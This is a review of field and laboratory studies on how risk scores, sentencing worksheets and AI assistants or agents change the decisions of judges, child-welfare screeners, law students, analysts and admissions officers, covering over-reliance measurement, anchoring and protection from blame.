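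The advice raised agreement by about the same amount in both places, but it moved decisions in different directions. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and the clearest shift was toward bail. In Utah, the judges' decisions were much harsher than the tool's recommendations, and the advice raised the share of people released without bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. Whether risk scores make judges stricter or more lenient therefore depends on how the judges were already deciding and how local officials filled in the grid.

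In both places, decisions changed most where judges had most often gone against the tool's recommendation. This is partly because those decisions had more room to change. Judges in Utah were already strict in 85% of the cases where the tool recommended it, which left little room for an increase. It is therefore useful to measure how much of the original disagreement disappeared. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% with it, so the advice removed almost a fifth of the disagreement. In Utah it removed about a tenth.

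Without the advice, Utah judges' decisions also had almost no relation to what the tool would have recommended. They released 20% of the people the tool would have recommended releasing and 15% of the people it would not. In Dane County, where the relation was much stronger, the figures were 85% and 57%. One possible reason for the difference is that Utah's judges had little information about each case and did not always look up the criminal record on which the PSA depends.

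### Comparing errors that nobody can count

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, researchers need to know how often judges make mistakes. But they can observe only the outcome of the decision the judge made, a limitation called the selective labels problem. The records therefore show when a signature bond went badly but not when bail was unnecessary, so the judge's full error rate is unknown.

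Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a randomised trial can still reveal the difference between the error rates of judges with and without advice. Consider everyone who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. They fall into two groups:

share who would stay out of trouble = share released who did + share given bail needlessly

The records contain only the first term on the right. But the trial assigned advice to cases at random, so the total on the left should be the same in both halves of the trial. If the advice raises the first term, it must lower the second by the same amount.

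In Imai and colleagues' earlier counts from Dane County, 494 of the 943 people (52.4%) in cases without the advice received signature bonds and were not rearrested. With the advice, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. Needless bail must therefore have fallen by 0.7 points. The other kind of error, giving a signature bond to someone who was then rearrested, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The judge's combined error rate was thus a little under 2 points lower with the advice, but the trial cannot show whether it fell, for example, from 30% to 28% or from 45% to 43%.

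A difference that small could easily be chance. Using updated data and adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors about rearrest, violent rearrest or missed court dates. Even the best rule they could find for using PSA scores to decide when to show the advice would have cut errors about rearrest by only 1 point.

The same subtraction gives a different result in Utah, though the figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The share of defendants whom judges released and police then rearrested rose by about 0.8 percentage points, while needless bail fell by about 4.5. If the two errors are equally bad, the judges did better with the advice. But most defendants in the study were not rearrested, so almost any increase in releases would look like an improvement by this measure. About one in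 six of the additional people released was rearrested, which is close to the rate for all defendants, so the judges may have become more lenient without getting better at choosing whom to release.

Whether that is progress depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis of the Utah decisions with many different weightings of the two. The more weight they gave to avoiding unnecessary bail, the stronger the case was for showing judges the advice.

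All of this assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That is very plausible in Utah, where defendants could not have known what the judge had read. It is slightly less certain in Dane County, because the judge or a lawyer could have mentioned the scores at the hearing.

### Do the trials rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not generally over-rely on risk tools, citing the Dane County trial and Virginia, where the influence of risk scores on sentencing faded over time. They think this evidence should ease fears that the tools cause automation bias.

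They write that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the rate was 75.5%; the agreement rate without the advice was 69.9%, which appears to be the figure they used. More importantly, neither number measures reliance by itself. A judge who agrees with a tool 75% of the time has been influenced only slightly if she would have agreed 70% of the time anyway, but a great deal if she would have agreed 40% of the time. The same applies to overrides. Rejecting a quarter of the recommendations looks independent, but the Dane County judge would have departed from nearly a third of them without seeing them.

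With the right comparison, the trials still support the review's conclusion about typical cases. Judges who routinely copied the tool would have agreed with it nearly all the time, but judges in Utah disagreed with it in more than half of cases even when they could see its advice. The effects are also similar in size to the effect in a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

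But a small average change can hide strong deference in some cases. A court could have seven judges with equal caseloads who, like the Dane County judge, would depart from about 57% of the tool's cash bail recommendations if they didn't see them. If six ignored the tool and the seventh imposed cash bail whenever the tool recommended it, the court's overall rate of following those recommendations would rise by about 8 points, almost exactly the rise in Dane County. A single judge who thinks carefully in the morning and copies the tool for the last seventh of her cases would produce the same figure. So would a judge who considers the advice carefully every time and changes her mind only in close cases.

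The average can also hide movement away from the advice. If a judge follows the tool in ten cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, and rejects it in four where she would otherwise have agreed, the tool has changed fourteen decisions, but agreement rises by only six. For the harsh recommendations in Dane County, the advice must have changed at least 8% of decisions, but the counts alone are also consistent with a much higher percentage.

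The influence appears to have been uneven. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the rise in agreement was clearest for white defendants and for men. Imai and colleagues' early analysis of the same trial found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men at high risk. The 13-point drop in signature bonds among people with a score of 5 also suggests uneven influence, but Griffin and colleagues chose that group as an example, so it may not be typical of high scores.

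The trials cannot detect deference when the judge would have made the same decision without the advice. Suppose she follows a recommendation for release without opening the file, but would also have released the person after reading all of it. Her decision is the same with or without the recommendation, so D(0) and D(1) are identical and the measured influence is zero. Deference does no immediate harm in such cases, but the same habit could cause harm when a file contains something unexpected.

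The judge may also have learned the PSA's points system, which is simple enough to apply in cases where she could not see the tool's advice. The PSA would then influence decisions in both halves of the trial, and the difference between them would understate its effect. The researchers assume that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others, and they used only each person's first arrest to make that more plausible. This prevents a judge from relying on her memory of a particular defendant's score, but she could still remember how the scoring works.

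Deferring completely to the PSA would have been a mistake in Dane County if needless bail is at least as bad as a release that goes wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA in every case would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed, with or without its advice. They found the same for Llama 3, an early language model, when they gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between bail and release. The judge's modest response to the PSA may therefore have been sensible, or the judge may even have given it too much weight.

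### Why the judges moved

We cannot tell from either trial why the advice changed decisions, partly because the printout gave judges a recommendation, three scores and a summary of the person's criminal history all at once. A Utah judge who released more people after reading the printouts might have deferred to the recommendations, or she might have noticed that some defendants had no convictions, which she could have found out with a search. In the second case she was responding to the facts and might have made the same decisions without the scores. In Dane County the prosecutor and defence lawyer saw the printout too, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

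The direction of the changes offers some evidence about why judges followed the advice. If they did so only to protect themselves from blame, and worried mainly about releasing someone dangerous, harsh recommendations should have changed their decisions most. That fits Dane County but not Utah, where lenient recommendations accounted for nearly all the changes. Fear of blame could still be part of the explanation in Utah, because a judge can point to an official recommendation if a release goes badly. Selective use is harder to reconcile with either result, because a judge who accepted advice only when it matched her leaning would rarely switch between bail and release.

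Learning from information is possible in both places, but the Dane County scores seem to have offered little to learn, because they predicted missed court dates only weakly. The judge wasn't necessarily careless, since nobody had yet measured how well the PSA worked there, and it was reasonable to give some weight to a tool that other courts used.

Trials that only show or withhold advice also cannot separate the effect of receiving any score from the effect of receiving that particular score. Seeing a number might make a judge more cautious or attentive, whatever the number is. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, separates these two effects. A courtroom trial would do this by comparing judges who all see advice, but not all the same advice, in similar cases.

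## Testing whether judges follow wrong or arbitrary advice

The sharpest test of whether judges weigh advice or defer to it is to vary the advice and see whether they can tell good from bad. A judge who weighs advice should follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, provided the case file gives her some chance of noticing the mistake, while a judge who defers will follow it equally often in both cases. Researchers could not distinguish these two kinds of judge in the bail trials because nobody knew which individual recommendations were wrong.

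The quantity to measure is over-reliance. In cases where the advice is wrong,

over-reliance = rate of the advised error with the advice − rate of the same error without it

The subtraction matters because judges make many of a tool's mistakes on their own. If a clerk has recorded the wrong charge, the file will mislead a judge whether or not she also sees a score based on it. Counting every accepted mistake as over-reliance would include errors the judge would have made anyway.

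Suppose two judges, Ames and Boyd, each choose between probation and jail in the same 100 cases, and we know the right choice in every one. The tool recommends the right choice in 80 cases and the wrong one in the other 20. Without the tool, the judges would be right equally often.

| | Either judge without advice | Ames with advice | Boyd with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions where the tool is right (80 cases) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
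| Same error as the tool where it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Right decisions overall | 68 | 79 | 74 |
| Decisions that match the tool | 64 | 77 | 82 |

Right advice helps both judges equally, adding 12 right decisions for each. Wrong advice raises Ames's error rate from 40% to 45% and Boyd's from 40% to 70%, so her over-reliance is 5 percentage points and his is 30. Both judges give up half of their disagreements with the tool when it is right. Boyd also gives up half when it is wrong, while Ames gives up only one in twelve.

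Both judges do better with the tool than without it, so a court that checked only their overall accuracy would be satisfied with both. But suppose the tool got worse and was wrong in 50 of the 100 cases, and the judges responded to it as before. Ames would decide 70 cases correctly, still more than the 65 either judge would get right alone, but Boyd would decide only 57 or 58 correctly.

Over-reliance measures the harm that wrong advice does, but judges are not always at fault for following it. A good test therefore mixes right and wrong advice and uses errors that an attentive person could catch.

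Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi put hard questions to 3,132 people and offered deliberately wrong AI suggestions in a study released in July 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Participants could always answer that they did not know. With the suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. This is severe over-reliance, but the participants never received good advice, so we cannot tell whether they would have followed it more readily than the wrong advice. People who don't know the answer also find it hard to notice that a suggestion is wrong.

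### Sentencing without an answer key

The example of Ames and Boyd depends on knowing the right sentence, and nobody in a real court knows it. Researchers have three ways around this problem.

Researchers can look for arithmetic or input errors. If a worksheet adds 3 and 2 and gets 6, the resulting recommendation is wrong by the tool's own rules, regardless of what sentence the offender deserves. Researchers can redo the sum and see whether sentences follow the printed recommendation or the correct one. The correct recommendation isn't necessarily the best sentence, though, so a judge who follows a mistaken one may still happen to impose a good sentence.

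Researchers can also test judges with advice that breaks a legal rule, such as a recommendation of six years for an offence with a five-year maximum. This advice is wrong no matter who the judge is, but the test only works for questions that the law settles. A judge who always catches illegal recommendations might still accept every legal one without thinking.

The remaining approach is to assign advice at random within a defensible range. If 24 and 36 months are both reasonable for an offence, a coin toss can decide which the tool recommends. Because neither recommendation is wrong, this design can't measure over-reliance, but it can measure influence. The coin toss is unrelated to the case, so any difference between the two groups' sentences is due to the advice. Suppose the average sentence is 27 months when the tool recommends 24 and 33 months when it recommends 36. A 12-month difference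 in the advice produced a 6-month difference in the sentences, so the average weight on the advice is 0.5. Researchers can calculate this without knowing what any judge would have decided alone.

Giving the tool's advice a lot of weight in such a test does not prove that judges are deferential, since the tool's past accuracy may justify that weight. The result is still troubling for the defendant, because random assignment has added months to his sentence.

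### Mistakes that nobody planted

Planting errors in real cases would be hard to justify, so researchers have looked for accidental ones. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012), the study closest to the courtroom question, uses mistakes in Maryland's advisory sentencing guidelines. Officials calculate a score on a worksheet and look up the recommended range of sentences, so the guidelines are an algorithm that people carry out by hand.

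Bushway and colleagues studied cases in which the sentence recommended by the guidelines had sometimes been miscalculated. A miscalculation changes the recommendation but not the crime, so they could compare sentences in cases that should have received the same recommendation but did not all receive it. Agreement with the guidelines would be little evidence that judges follow them, because judges and the people who wrote the guidelines hold similar views about which crimes are serious.

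According to the 2011 working paper that preceded the article, about a tenth of the recommendations contained errors. For drug offences, the recommendation itself had about half the effect that its overall correlation with sentences would suggest. For example, if recommendations that were 12 months longer generally went with sentences that were 10 months longer, a mistake that added 12 months to the recommendation would have added about 5 months to the sentence. The other half of the correlation came from judges and guidelines responding to the same facts.

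When a recommendation in a violent case was mistakenly too high, judges again discounted it by about half, but they went along more with recommendations that were mistakenly too low. Judges who feared blame would be expected to do the opposite. Lawyers may partly explain the pattern, because a defence lawyer has every reason to recheck a range that looks too high, while a prosecutor who has already agreed a plea deal has less reason to recheck one that looks too low. For property offences, Bushway and colleagues found no sign that the guidelines influenced sentences directly. They suggest that judges see so many property cases that they do not need the recommendation.

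Maryland's judges had a worksheet in every case, so the comparison measures how far wrong advice moves sentences from where correct advice would have put them, not the effect of having advice at all. Mistakes may also be more common in complicated cases, where judges might rely more on any guidance. And because the recommendation came from the state's official guidelines, some judges may just have been following the rules.

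Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled faulty advice better. These hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. A software fault made some database searches return zeros, so some families' scores were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared calls with the same displayed score but different correct scores.

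Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Their extra suspicion appears to have been justified, because after visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

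The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. It was only at the top of the scale that they were noticeably less likely to investigate overestimated cases. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Most false alarms therefore led to an investigation, although some of these families would have been investigated anyway.

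Nobody can work out how many, because the county has no record of similar calls in which workers saw no score. Decisions from before the tool was introduced might have served as a baseline, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct the faulty scores those calls would have received. Their study shows that workers could often tell a wrong score from a right one, but it does not measure over-reliance.

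After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the flag, up from 58% before. But they investigated roughly the same share of these calls however low the displayed score was. If the scores had caused the rise, it should have been smaller where the fault made the displayed score too low. Perhaps the workers had learned from the tool which kinds of families to worry about, or perhaps the fault happened to affect calls that sounded alarming by themselves.

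De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors partly because they could still open the original records and partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave a score without listing the facts behind it. A list might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records. Dane County's PSA printout included a summary of this kind. In other settings, people have been worse at finding a tool's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

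### Advice with a legal answer

Correct answers are easier to establish in debt cases. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff must first check that the company's papers meet legal requirements, such as evidence that it owns the debt and sued before the deadline. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the relevant passages from the file.

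The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases from Los Angeles, with up to 10 minutes for each. Three research assistants had independently checked each case against written guidelines, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

On average across seven requirements, the unaided students were right about 88% of the time. The aided students were right about 94% of the time and took about a quarter less time. The assistant alone would have scored about 93%, so the aided students would have done almost as well by copying it.

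To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the decisions the assistant got wrong and compared how many the aided and unaided students got right. The aided students got most of them right, but generally somewhat fewer than the unaided students did. The difference appeared across the requirements but was only a few cases for each, and the benefit from correct advice was larger. These figures are imprecise because the assistant was wrong on only about 100 of some 1,400 decisions.

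The students could check the advice quickly, which probably helped. If the assistant reported that a borrower's last payment was in December 2022, a student could click through to the page to check. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they can verify makes them less likely to. A judge could check a recommended sentence against a statutory maximum in the same way, but not a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the case file can't show whether the prediction will come true.

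Court staff might respond differently from the students, in ways that make over-reliance hard to interpret. Staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case and no standard checklist. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had granted all six. If the assistant missed the same defects, staff who accepted its advice would show no over-reliance, because they would have made those errors anyway. Low measured over-reliance can mean that people use advice carefully or that they do poor work without it, so researchers should report the error rates with and without advice and the difference between them.

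### Advice chosen by a coin toss

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to assess a fictional advice programme for farms with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*). The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, and then recommend what should happen to the programme.

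Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one an analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option but had instructions to change position if the evidence contradicted it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

On the four choices of method, analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had made no difference. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent argued for it than if the agent argued for the alternative. The share who followed the agent ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

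Some of the analysts may have had no preference, so they could take the agent's suggestion without giving up a view of their own. But the agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a side before hearing its arguments. Mediafax reports that 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

The trial does not establish that the analysts stopped thinking. TecnoAndroid objects that following a persuasive and methodologically sound argument is not the same as giving up one's independence. That is fair, and the agents had no wrong options to recommend. But an equally honest argument for the other option would have persuaded most of the same people. They seem to have judged whether the agent's case was good without asking how good the opposing case was. That is a narrower failure than deference, but it still means the coin toss determined what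 most of them chose.

The choices of method also affected the conclusions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the coin tosses alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's direct attempt to influence the final recommendation had a weaker and less certain effect: 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it did not. By that stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. In court, a language model's memo might likewise have most of its influence before anyone discusses the sentence, by describing an injury as serious or an apology as sincere.

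The analysts did not accurately report how much the agent had influenced them. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis may have been right that COMPAS made no difference, but these results are a reason to give little weight to such statements, even sincere ones.

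Herdağdelen and colleagues compared agents with opposite leanings and had no randomly chosen group without an agent, so the trial measures how much an agent's leaning matters, not whether analysts were better or worse off with one. Another 11 analysts chose to work alone. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, but those who worked alone were also less experienced. The researchers made the leanings deliberately strong, as Obozrevatel notes, so an ordinary agent might have less influence.

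Admissions officers at a selective American university, by contrast, hardly reacted to arbitrary differences in advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports on 19,545 applications from 2022. The researchers trained two models on slightly different past data, and the two were about equally good at predicting admission. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it. This let the researchers vary the advice without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

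The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average difference of about two points. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so the true effect probably lies between a decrease of 0.2 percentage points and an increase of 1.1. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, although one would expect it to if officers were following the score.

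These figures are small, but the admission rate is also low. About 4% of applicants shown with the lower score were admitted, so an extra 1.1 percentage points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out an effect close in size to the one on Anthropic's analysts, but not a modest one. It also cannot show whether seeing a score at all changed decisions, because officers saw one for every applicant.

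Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score, because the models had learned to predict officers' decisions and officers mostly made the same decisions whichever score they saw. Someone who saw only the university's records could easily have concluded that officers were following the algorithm.

The form of the advice may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. The admissions score was only a number, shown alongside essays and recommendation letters, and officers used it mainly to decide which applications to read early. The agent gave reasons in conversation with people who were still forming their opinions. Most courtroom risk tools resemble the admissions score, but a language model's memo or draft ruling is closer to the agent. The modest effects in the PSA trials are therefore weak evidence that drafts would also have modest effects.

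### From analysts, students and screeners to judges

Only the Maryland study involved judges passing sentence, and its advice came from a worksheet. The other studies used newer technology or better comparisons, but their participants' work differs from a judge's in ways that could make them more or less likely to rely too much on advice.

Judges have one safeguard that the others lacked, which is that lawyers can challenge the advice. An analyst whose agent favoured one method heard nobody argue for the alternative. At a contested sentencing hearing, the side that dislikes the advice has a reason to find and point out its mistakes. This protection is weaker when both sides have already agreed on a sentence, or when the defence cannot see how the tool reached its answer. It may also fail when neither side wants a mistake corrected, for instance because the correction would undo a plea deal.

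Unlike the analysts, who assessed imaginary farms, judges also decide about real people and may have to defend their reasons on appeal. But high stakes do not reliably make people independent of advice. The Allegheny County workers were deciding about real children, and they still investigated most of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake. They may have thought an unnecessary visit was a smaller error than leaving a child in danger, and a judge may likewise think that jailing someone unnecessarily is a smaller error than releasing someone dangerous.

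Unlike many judges, the screeners could consult the original records and had handled enough calls to recognise a worrying one without the tool. Experienced judges have similar knowledge of common offences, but someone who joins the bench after a tool is introduced may never develop it. The students had a different advantage because the file contained the answer to each of their questions.

None of these studies varied when people saw the advice or whose advice they thought it was, so they reveal little about why anyone followed it. Maryland's results suggest that a court should look first at unusual cases. If judges rely least on recommendations for the crimes they sentence most often, wrong advice should do the most harm in unusual cases, where a statistical tool also has the fewest past examples to learn from.

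## Separating information, anchoring, machine authority and protection from blame

Once a court knows that a tool's advice changes a judge's decisions, it can look for the reason by keeping the advice the same and varying one aspect of how the judge receives it. Researchers have compared predictions with and without a recommendation, advice given before and after a first judgment, advice from machines and from people, and decisions made under more and less public scrutiny. Most of this research concerns bail or uses members of the public instead of judges.

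### A recommendation added to a known risk

If advice affects judges only by informing them, a recommendation that contains no new information should not change their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this using a change to bail decisions in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a court officer would phone a judge, describe the defendant and the alleged crime, and often mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). In June 2011, a new state law introduced a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail, with no recommendation for people at high risk. Officers still calculated the risk levels the same way.

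The level came from a points total that the judge did not hear. Up to 5 points was low, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 or more was high. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points. A defendant would have 13 if he was charged with a new offense while another case was pending (7 points), had earlier misdemeanor and felony convictions (2 and 1), had a history of drug abuse (2) and was on probation for a felony (1). If he had also once missed court over a criminal traffic charge, he would have 14, and the law would not recommend his release.

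Albright compared defendants on either side of this line. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for the group below the line and "high" for the group above it, and the "high" group had more felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the effect of the recommendation is the remaining 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

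The law also made discussion of the risk level compulsory, where before it had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the level, part of the change could be due to the prediction rather than the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient decisions of 30% to 40%. The true range is probably wider, because this calculation treats the 80% as exact and the data from before the law cover less than three months.

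A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk points, so judges had little need for an officer to tell them that these defendants were low risk. Before the law, 66% of them were released without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, based on the change relative to high-risk defendants.

The recommendation therefore probably didn't work only by informing judges about risk. Albright argues that it protected them from blame for releases that went badly, because after the law they could answer critics by pointing to the recommendation. In McKay's article, Albright says that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

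### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

In McLaughlin and Spiess's bail example, fear of an inquiry lowered a judge's cut-off for release from 25% to 20%. A lenient recommendation can raise it. The cut-off is

cost of needless jail / (cost of needless jail + cost of a bad release)

If the judge gives a needless detention a weight of 1 and a bad release a weight of 3, as in that example, her cut-off is 25%. Now suppose that a recommendation to release protects her from some of the blame, so that she gives a bad release a weight of only 2. Her cut-off rises to 33%, and she releases a man whose risk she puts at 30%, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

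That is Albright's account. In McLaughlin and Spiess's version, the judge instead incurs an extra penalty for jailing someone needlessly when the advice was to release him. If this raises her total penalty for needless jail from 1 to 1.5, her cut-off is again 33%. The cut-off is also 33% for a judge who has no fear of blame but now agrees with the legislature that needless jail is 50% worse than she used to think. Bail records would look identical in all three cases, but few people would say the last judge was deferring to a machine, because she has accepted an elected body's view of how to weigh two harms.

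Albright's data include no measure of blame, so they cannot distinguish these judges. Judges may also have followed the recommendation for convenience. To override it, a judge had to give the officer a reason, and although a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do, agreeing was still easier. In an undated abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better than reduced liability does.

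The pattern across defendants doesn't identify the cause either. Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Fear of blame could produce such an even rise, but so could judges following a rule that treated all these defendants alike.

Judges still required money bail for roughly half of the people whom the law recommended releasing without it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, because dropping money bail does not reduce the jail population if the defendant would have paid it. Albright also cites research by David Hausman on US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations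 from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge may feel worse about an error if she made it against advice, even when nobody else will ever know. In their model, extra aversion to such errors, whether it comes from her own regret or from other people's blame, distorts her decisions most when she is unsure and has no effect when she is certain. It can even be so strong that she would decide better with no recommendation, because fear of a mistake stops her from acting on what she alone knows about the defendant.

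### Before or after a first judgment

If anchoring explains a judge's response to advice, the advice should move her less when she sees it after settling on a sentence of her own. If she only learns from the advice, she should reach the same final sentence whether she sees it before or after forming her own view, because she ends up with the same information.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how the timing of an algorithm's advice affected predictions about bail. Participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's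 estimate first and those who never saw it.

This fits anchoring, but people who answer twice also think about the case twice, which could also explain the result. Researchers could test this with a group that answers twice without seeing any advice in between. They should also measure both accuracy and how far the advice moved people, because people might become more accurate by giving bad advice less weight or by giving good advice more.

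Agudo and colleagues ran experiments with simulated criminal cases. They copied the procedure of RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia, whose users see the tool's rating and then confirm or change it. In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI gave the right answer in the first two cases but contradicted all seven witnesses in the third. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, and the other half gave their own judgment first.

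In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. Only the second group had seen the AI's wrong advice when they answered, so the difference measures the influence of that advice and not of its timing.

To isolate the effect of timing, we have to compare the answers people gave when they could see the AI's rating. At this point, 43.2% of those who had already judged the case themselves answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of those who had not. That gap could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the AI was wrong in three cases, and 31.3% and 29.5% of the two groups, respectively, answered all three correctly.

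Judging first therefore gave people little protection. Of the 74 people in the first experiment who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong advice and 32 were right afterwards. Anchoring on the first number cannot explain this drop, because the first number was their own. They may have taken the AI's disagreement as evidence that they had misread the witnesses. The first experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of 20 percentage points from judging first, but the second suggests a benefit that large is unlikely.

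Few people adopted the wrong advice completely. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants gave the AI's answer when they saw it, while 67 chose "medium", between the AI's answer and the witnesses'. A test that counted only full agreement would have missed most of the wrong advice's effect.

These participants were not judges, and their mistakes had no consequences. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which order did matter. People choosing healthier ingredients for a meal accepted an AI's wrong advice less often if they had answered before seeing it. The effect of order may depend on the task or on how people give their answers.

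Even a large order effect in a courtroom would not prove that judges were anchored, because it could have other causes. A judge who sees a reassuring score first may pay less attention to the file. A judge who has already written down a sentence may be reluctant to change it, however good the advice is.

### A meaningless number, a machine or a person

Researchers can isolate anchoring by using a number that has no bearing on the case. In experiments from 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues found that plainly irrelevant numbers changed the sentences that legal professionals chose. Anchoring is the remaining explanation because such a number contains no information about the offender, gives nobody a reason to trust it, and offers no protection from blame if the sentence turns out badly. These experiments are closer to sentencing than the bail studies are, but they don't show how much of a real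 tool's influence comes from anchoring.

To test for trust in machines, researchers must instead give sensible advice and change only its source. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two such experiments, each with about 1,700 people in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. Participants read about a killing and answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on many past cases had the same information but disagreed. For half, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

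Neither experiment found a clear difference in how harsh participants were when the AI, rather than the judge, recommended prison. Harsher answers would have suggested that they trusted the AI more, and more lenient answers that they trusted the judge more. Watamura and colleagues also found no sign that people preferred the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, such as a wife killing a violent husband, although they had expected this. The circumstances themselves made a large difference to the answers, which in the first experiment averaged 3.4 with them and 5.2 without.

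Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may treat an AI's opinion as equal to a judge's, but their results would look the same if participants had ignored both opinions. If the two recommendations each pull a juror one point in opposite directions, her answer is the same as if neither had any effect. Adding a group who saw no recommendations would not have helped, because its average answer would have been the same too. To tell the two explanations apart, some participants would have had to see only the judge's recommendation and others only the AI's.

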